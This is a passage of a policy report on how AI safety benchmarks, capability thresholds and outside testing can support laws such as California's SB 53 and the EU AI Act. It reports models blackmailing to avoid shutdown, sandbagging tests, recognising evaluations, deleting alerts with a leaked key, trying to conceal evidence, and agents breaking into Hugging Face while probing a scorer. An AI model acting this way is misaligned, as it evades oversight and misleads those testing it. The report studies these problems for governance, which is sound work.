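| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

About half of the safety benchmarks followed capability closely. A typical capability benchmark correlates with the capability score at about 0.84 (the square root of 71%), so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with the score almost as strongly as the tests used to calculate it. The negative correlations mean that more capable models did worse, because they flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help with a weapon.

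With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.81 could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, and one of 0.33 could be from about −0.1 to 0.6. These ranges are narrow enough to separate TruthfulQA from the jailbreak tests, but too wide to rank the benchmarks in the middle of the table.

The compute column matters most for these laws because the EU and California single out the models with the most training compute for extra duties. If a regulator accepted TruthfulQA as proof of safety, those models would tend to get the best scores.

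Sometimes the correlation comes from how the score is calculated. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to accuracy times the error rate. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time scores 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that is always 99% confident and right 95% of the time scores 0.0016 + 0.0475, or about 0.05. The second model is overconfident but still gets a much better score because it makes fewer mistakes. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based only on the gap correlated at 0.20.

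A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are better off, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that such a benchmark can capture a real safety property, and conclude only that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. Researchers can also use a correlated benchmark to test whether a safety technique works, as long as they compare the same model before and after applying it. But comparing different models is a problem for regulators, because a model then gets credit for its general ability.

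A regulator could try to correct for capability. If models of a certain capability usually score 70% on a safety benchmark and one of them scores 76%, the extra 6 points are better evidence of safety work than the 76%. But a developer could then make its model's safety score look better by having the model do worse on the capability tests.

### Later audits of what the scores measure

Most of the 2024 models are now far behind the leaders, but newer work supports the main finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. The benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks, some positively and some negatively, than with one another. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

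They also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often disagree. Correlations among benchmarks for refusing harmful requests were frequently close to zero or negative. This disagreement gives a developer a choice of results to publish, though it doesn't prove that a test is bad, since safety has many parts. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a small Llama model that, after fine-tuning on school mathematics, gave far fewer harmful answers on one benchmark and more on another.

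A benchmark's results can depend more on its format than on its subject. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format, such as multiple choice or grading by another AI model, increased agreement between two benchmarks about twice as much as sharing a subject did.

A model's accuracy score on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, can reflect its reasoning ability as well as its bias. A typical question mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlates more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

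Some scores don't even require a model to tell safe from unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and pick out the unsafe ones. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

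Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records as safe, but its F1 was only 0.70. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records would fix this, because the program that always answers "unsafe" would then score 0.5, the same as guessing.

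AgentHarm, another benchmark in the same audit, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that correctly identified only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe, ranked as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm. The benchmark's main score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses a task from one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe, and a more capable successor that attempts the same harmful tasks would look worse.

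### Publishing the best of many versions

Ren and colleagues counted Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark because developers often treat people's preferences as a sign that a model does what people want. Meta privately tested 27 versions on this leaderboard, now called LMArena, before releasing Llama 4. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found that some other companies could also test versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted another 16 versions from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

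To see what luck alone could do, they submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of Δ points means winning a vote with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

so 17 points correspond to winning about 52% of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

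LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error. But a company that sees both scores can publish the higher one, and so benefit from random variation within that margin.

The two sides disagree much more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and in one passage they report about 50 points for 20 versions, but in another about 100 points for ten. LMArena estimates about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. The gain depends heavily on how widely the versions' scores vary. The best of 20 random draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. The best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies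 a standard deviation of only 5. LMArena says that Singh and colleagues chose their spread arbitrarily.

LMArena also replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the site could handle, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena was defending its own rules and several of its critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

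New votes remove most of the luck, because a version that was lucky the first time probably won't be lucky again. Most safety benchmarks use a fixed set of questions, so their scores aren't corrected in this way. New votes don't correct for training aimed at the test, however. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, and so can't show what would happen in the Arena itself. This weakens the experiment as a criticism of LMArena but makes it more relevant to most safety benchmarks, which also use fixed questions.

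### Training to a safety test

Anthropic has published the clearest case of a released model whose safety training resembled the test. The company had found that Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in them. The average rate of bad behaviour across three tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

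However, this kind of training did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate automated audit that used other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

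Training the model instead on conversations in which a user facing an ethical problem asks for advice produced the same improvement on the dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. A regulator who saw only the dilemma scores could not have told the two models apart.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a larger gap in *Conditional misalignment*. Earlier research had shown that training a model on code with hidden security flaws may lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of such code and ordinary helpful conversations, which had been proposed as a remedy. The remedy appeared to work on the standard questions. Even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were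 harmful or otherwise misaligned.

The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers like code. Flawed code made up only 20% of the training data, but 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned. The researchers got a similar result when they trained the models on the flawed code first and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. The models had clean scores on the standard questions but behaved badly when something in the prompt resembled the code.

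The experiment is artificial, since no company sets out to train on flawed code. The remedies did make bad behaviour rarer, even on the code-like prompts. But real training data contains some bad examples among many good ones, and a developer could get clean results in this way without knowing that anything was wrong.

Good behaviour sometimes carries over to new situations, though developers can't count on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on documents about its principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems improved its conduct in tests that looked nothing like this material. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI reports that a similar approach helped close to the training material, but the benefit disappeared when the models worked as agents.

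### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and developers now routinely discuss it in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic calls Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness significant and says the model doesn't always put this awareness into words. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, from the same month, reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. According to a forum post by Ivanov, the outside evaluator Apollo Research cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

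Counting models' remarks about being tested understates how often they recognise a test if they don't always mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead describes an experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore carry some information about whether they are being tested, but this doesn't establish that they act on it.

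Different ways of measuring whether a model recognizes that it is being tested also give different results. In eight experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that only one of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant. A developer could therefore report a low rate on one measure even if its model would have a high rate on another.

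Two kinds of evidence link recognising a test to changes in a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being in a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. Recognition may not have caused those refusals, because an obviously harmful request might prompt both the remark and the refusal. More convincing evidence comes from experiments that directly strengthened or weakened a model's internal sense of being in a test. This changed how models behaved, including whether they complied with harmful requests. Recognition can therefore affect behaviour, but the size of the effect probably varies too much between models and tests for a regulator to subtract a standard amount from a score.

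In a post about mistakes in Anthropic's training, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that training a model on fake opportunities to misbehave, or on examples that look like them, might make it better at recognising tests. A developer's score could then improve both because the model had practised on similar examples and because it could tell when it was being tested, and neither improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

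Better results don't always reassure evaluators. In its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had seen the model reason about its test environment, and OpenAI had reported that the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks that ordinary tests before release can't settle the matter, and that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI made a similar point when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in all settings.

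About two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The agents could already produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject any they had obtained improperly. In a separate summary, Greenblatt writes that learning about the scorer to trick or tamper with it was the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning.

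That was a test of hacking ability, so it isn't direct evidence that models manipulate safety scores. But it does mean that a model, as well as its developer, can distort a score. A penalty for companies that sabotage tests, like the one in the Center for AI Policy's draft, would not deter this, because nobody at the company has to intend it.

### What a safety score needs before a law can rest on it

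A legal safety score should measure one stated danger. HELM Safety, a widely used test suite, averages five benchmarks into one number, which people commonly treat as a measure of a model's safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues that a test is valid only if the property it is supposed to measure exists and causes the model's answers. Both conditions are easier to check for "refuses to help make a nerve agent" than for "safe". The regulator should also publish how closely the score correlates with capability across many models. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two benchmarks across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

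Before adopting a score, officials could try to beat it with systems they plainly don't want, such as one that calls everything unsafe or refuses every request. This check would have exposed R-Judge's problem in minutes. Desai and colleagues found that models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on tests of whether they answer harmless ones, so a law that used only refusal scores would push developers towards models that refuse too much.

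The test situations should be new to the model, and someone other than the developer should write them after training ends. Rewording the old questions is not enough, as the code-like prompts in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment show. The situations should also resemble real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed consist of single exchanges, while agents such as those that attacked Hugging Face work for hours or days and can act together.

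The developer should have to submit the version it will release and disclose the score from every official attempt, with a margin of error. Researchers often omit the margin. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a review that found only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Evaluation awareness is the hardest problem to fix with a better test, because a more capable model may still recognise a more realistic test. Regulators would need evidence beyond the test, such as records of how the model behaves in the company's own daily work. If those records show misconduct that the test missed, the score should lose its legal effect until someone can explain the difference.

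No benchmark described here clearly meets all these conditions. Until one does, a law can rely more on failures than on passes. If a model helps with a weapon in a well-designed test, it can and will do so in at least one situation, which is a sound reason to require safeguards. A model may pass because it behaves well everywhere or because its safety training covered only the test, so a pass alone should not release a developer from its duties.

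## Capability thresholds and disputes over whether a model has crossed them

A capability threshold imposes duties on a developer once a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as give a beginner real help with a biological weapon. The amount of compute used to train the model doesn't matter, so even a small distilled model crosses a threshold if it learns to break into well-defended computer systems. In practice, finding out whether a model has such an ability is mostly left to the company that wants to sell it.

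### From a feared harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one. The table sets out the High threshold for cyberattacks, from the feared harm to the safeguards. Details of the tests come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

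| Step | OpenAI's choice for cyberattacks | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | How bad a harm must be to count |
| Define the ability | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | How demanding and how precise the wording is |
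| Choose tests | Hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks | The tasks, the tools and the number of attempts |
| Set a margin | A model that passes all three tests counts as High, although the tests can't prove that it is | The pass marks, and how much doubt is enough |
| Decide | A group of senior staff recommends; company leaders accept or reject | How to weigh conflicting evidence |
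| Apply safeguards | Protection against theft, misuse and a model that acts against the company's intentions | Which safeguards are good enough |

The developer has discretion at every step, starting with how severe a harm its thresholds are meant to cover. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion in damage would far exceed SB 53's figure but fall well short of the level of harm OpenAI used to set its thresholds. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

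The tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for instance, have no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond. OpenAI therefore regards strong results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High level.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, was the first to pass all three. It completed 12 of the 15 attacks on simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. Such figures depend on small decisions by the testers. Four of the 15 scenarios were new, and without them the score would have been 10 out of 11, or 91% instead of 80%. In one of the new scenarios, the model found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log. It used the key to delete the alerts it had set off and then finished the task. OpenAI fixed the mistake and recorded a failure after the model failed the repaired version. Real networks contain mistakes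 like that too, so another tester might reasonably have recorded a success.

But Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, found that it solved none of the challenges in a set built around long, multi-stage attacks. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards. This practice makes sense when leaving out necessary safeguards could do much more harm than applying unnecessary ones. Unnecessary safeguards cost money and annoy some users, but without necessary ones the model could help somebody carry out a serious attack.

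### Laws that hold developers to what they wrote

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reduces that risk. The law lets the developer set the thresholds. Committee amendments added capability thresholds to the bill in July 2025. In its bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for companies' plans.

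Once a company has published its framework, it must follow it, and only the Attorney General can sue over a breach. The duty applies only to developers above California's compute threshold, so a developer can still avoid enforcement of its capability thresholds by keeping its compute below that level.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works in a similar way. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework, defines tiers of risk and explains which risks it will accept. Since May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has served both as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI divides cyberattack capabilities into three tiers. It promises to include safety margins and to record why it accepts a risk and what would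 undermine that judgement. If it finds that it has failed to follow the EU code, it also promises to make a plan to correct the failure.

This approach uses companies' own knowledge of their models, but it gives them an incentive to promise less, because violations of a strict, specific threshold are easier to detect and penalize than violations of a vague one. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

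### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes the case as a possible first test of the law.

The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For models with High cyber capability, OpenAI required several safeguards, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work. OpenAI attached no further condition to that requirement, but in the next column, which explains the risk, it wrote that a model able to get around the company's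 controls would be dangerous "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". By this it meant the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the requirement literally and concluded that OpenAI needed the safeguards because it was treating the model as High. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy. In a note in the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning explicit. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

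The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI's interpretation has some support, because the sentence about autonomy gives the only reason in that row for guarding against the model itself as well as against malicious users. But if OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a condition, it could have written that into the requirement. OpenAI also announced its interpretation alongside the release that the stricter reading would have affected.

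There was little room for dispute over whether the safeguards were in place. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model only after the fact. It acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use, although it thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. If the requirement applied, OpenAI probably had not met it.

On OpenAI's reading, the remaining question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this ability. It said that the model had not shown it in substitute tests and that internal experts agreed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. This makes the ability harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove autonomy in OpenAI's sense,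 because the Center's own specialists were involved.

OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out. It also couldn't reliably measure long-range autonomy, but it treated the model as lacking that ability because it hadn't been demonstrated. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the disputed safeguards even under its own interpretation.

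The legal answer under SB 53 isn't clear. The law protects statements about compliance that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances, which could help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public. It has no matching exception for failing to follow a framework, although the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

In February, California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have become public since. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*).

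On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, but mainly over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the unfair competition law. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. A judgment may not settle what the disputed row of the framework required in February.

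### Doubt at the higher thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

These two kinds of decision need different evidence. For a known weapon, testers can compare a model's advice with established procedures, and reasonable doubt is enough to justify safeguards. To place a model below a threshold, a developer has to argue that an ability is absent. This is especially hard for novel weapons, because there is no established procedure to compare with the model's ideas. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would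 catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Treating a model as over the threshold when in doubt also restricts OpenAI more at the Critical level than at the High level. OpenAI can add safeguards to a High model and release it, but in its Preparedness Framework it promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have Critical cyber capabilities.

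OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and many tasks had to wait until they met the new standard. Its expanded monitoring used extra computation equal to about 20% of the inference being monitored. Some training and testing of Astra continued.

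Whether that kept the promise depends on whether a model that "may" be Critical triggers the halt at all, and whether the new security rules count as the Critical standard that would allow work to resume. OpenAI spoke of slowing down, and said it would revise the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. Its announcement is evidence against concealment, since outsiders would have struggled to discover Astra's test results. It also shows that a lot of money can depend on the word "may" when a threshold calls for stopping work.

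### A trial with 153 beginners

Most of this evidence is indirect, because it comes from tests of models rather than of the people who might misuse them. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI reports that every model it compared beat the median expert on questions about failed virology experiments but did worse than the median expert on questions about published laboratory procedures. Neither result shows whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work.

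*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and simplified some steps. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests removed. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

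The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

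The trial is weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, so someone more skilled might have got much more out of the same models.

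OpenAI sets its High threshold for biology at "meaningful" help for beginners, compared with the tools available in 2021, which is close to what the trial measured. But OpenAI doesn't put a number on "meaningful", so the trial's results can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold. One company could place its model below the threshold because the trial found no significant difference, while another could apply safeguards because of the upper end of the range. OpenAI already treats its recent models as High in biology.

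Direct evidence is also expensive and slow. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours of paid time in total, before the cost of staff, equipment and materials. The work ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the models that participants had used for most of the trial were several generations old. A regulator that required a trial like this for every new model would always get the results after newer models had been released. Such trials are more useful for checking what the faster tests mean, for instance whether a high score on virology questions predicts any success in a laboratory.

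### How a model can stay below a threshold

Weak elicitation is the easiest way for a developer to understate what a model can do. Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 10% of attempts. A developer that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With 16 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

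1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81

OpenAI allowed 16 attempts on each simulated network and counted a single success as a pass. That is the right choice if an attacker could keep trying, but it is less appropriate if the first failure would alert the defenders.

Persistence and tools also affect how capable a model appears in tests. GPT-5.3-Codex often gave up or asked for hints during Irregular's tests, despite instructions not to, and the testers told it to continue. If they had let it stop the first time, they would have recorded a weaker result. In tests of biological knowledge, a model may refuse to answer because of its safety training, and marking the refusal as wrong makes the model look ignorant. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, which affected 30% of an earlier model's answers on one set of questions.

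A model can also deliberately underperform on tests. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about biology or chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome this or for a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The company now also treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do. These are sound rules, but outsiders can't easily tell how hard a developer tried to bring out a model's full ability. None of the results here shows that a company deliberately held back in its testing.

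The wording of a threshold can also leave a dangerous model below it. One part of OpenAI's Critical definition requires working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, several safety advocates told Nolan that the models seemed to have crossed the Critical threshold. Johnston agreed, based on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that "of all severity levels" leaves room for dispute because the attack may not have involved the most severe kind of flaw. A single break-in can hardly prove that a model meets a requirement covering "all" severity levels and "many" systems.

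The other part of the definition is easier to meet, requiring only that a model, given a general goal, devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target. The dispute is then over whether the strategy was novel and whether Hugging Face was hardened. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this in July, and said it would publish a technical report after its review. The wording may be this demanding for an honest reason, since Critical is meant for extreme cases. But a company that waits for proof that every term is met will apply the safeguards late.

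A developer can also change its framework, as OpenAI did in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. After the revision, it would consider releasing a High-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a Critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. It also removed persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the risks it tracked under the framework.

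OpenAI said it made the changes because it expected more capable models that would need reliable safeguards, was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, and had learned from a year of experience. It planned to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change for High-risk models may have been smaller than it sounds. The clause about rivals is harder to defend, because it lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

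OpenAI released o3 in the same month but didn't treat it as High in biology or cybersecurity, so the looser rule for High-risk models probably didn't affect that release. The timing alone is poor evidence of gaming, since a company that releases models often will nearly always have one coming soon.

The change in May 2026 may matter more in law. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, it explained that the document shows how its practices meet legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own approach and goes further than the law. The new document omits both the disputed requirement for safeguards on internal use and the promise to halt development at the Critical level. If the same dispute arose today, the Midas Project would have to base its claim on a document without the sentence it relied on in February. Companies have ordinary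 reasons to separate legal commitments from voluntary ones, and nothing public shows that OpenAI did so because of the dispute. Even so, breaking the stricter promises is now less likely to count as breaking the law.

SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. Outsiders would get a clue from the transparency report due at release, which must summarise the assessments the company made under its framework. A stronger rule would hold each model to the version in force when its testing began. The developer could still correct a bad threshold, but the correction would apply only to the next model.

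## Tests run by regulators and independent evaluators

A developer that tests its own model can report the lowest of several scores, test a weaker version or stop prompting the model early. An outside tester can prevent some of this. But the developer still benefits from a low score, so it has an incentive to influence which tests are used, which version of the model the tester gets and, under some rules, who the tester is. The table compares four arrangements that were in force or under discussion in December 2026.

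| | European Commission | UK and US government institutes | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Anthropic's draft federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The Commission or its experts | The institute | The auditor, subject to state approval of its methods | The evaluator |
| Who runs them | The Commission or its experts | The institute | A private auditor | A private evaluator |
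| Who pays | The public | The public | Usually the company | The company may |
| Access | Whatever officials demand, including source code | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the contract allows | Top models, the full risk report and answers to questions, under Anthropic's June framework |
| After a bad result | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model | No power to block it | No automatic consequence | Report to the Commerce Department, which can go to court |
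| What brings a model in | General-purpose status, or systemic risk | The developer's consent | The company's choice | Compute and company size, under the June framework |

### The European Commission's power to evaluate

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this when a developer's answers to a formal request for information aren't enough to judge whether it complies, or when officials want to investigate systemic risks. Developers have less influence here than under the other arrangements, because they can't choose the tester and the Commission can fine them for refusing access.

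So far the Commission has only requested information. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, explains that officials had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. In early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January. There is no public sign that officials have tested a model themselves, so outsiders cannot judge how good their tests are or how long they take.

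Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts doubt this because both companies were testing their models at the time.

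The Act's text can be read either way. The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real servers. But the Act defines such testing as something a company sets up outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and neither company meant its agents to escape. The exclusion is also weaker for a model already on sale. OpenAI's test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so if Sol was already on the EU market, the Act might apply to Sol but not to the other model.

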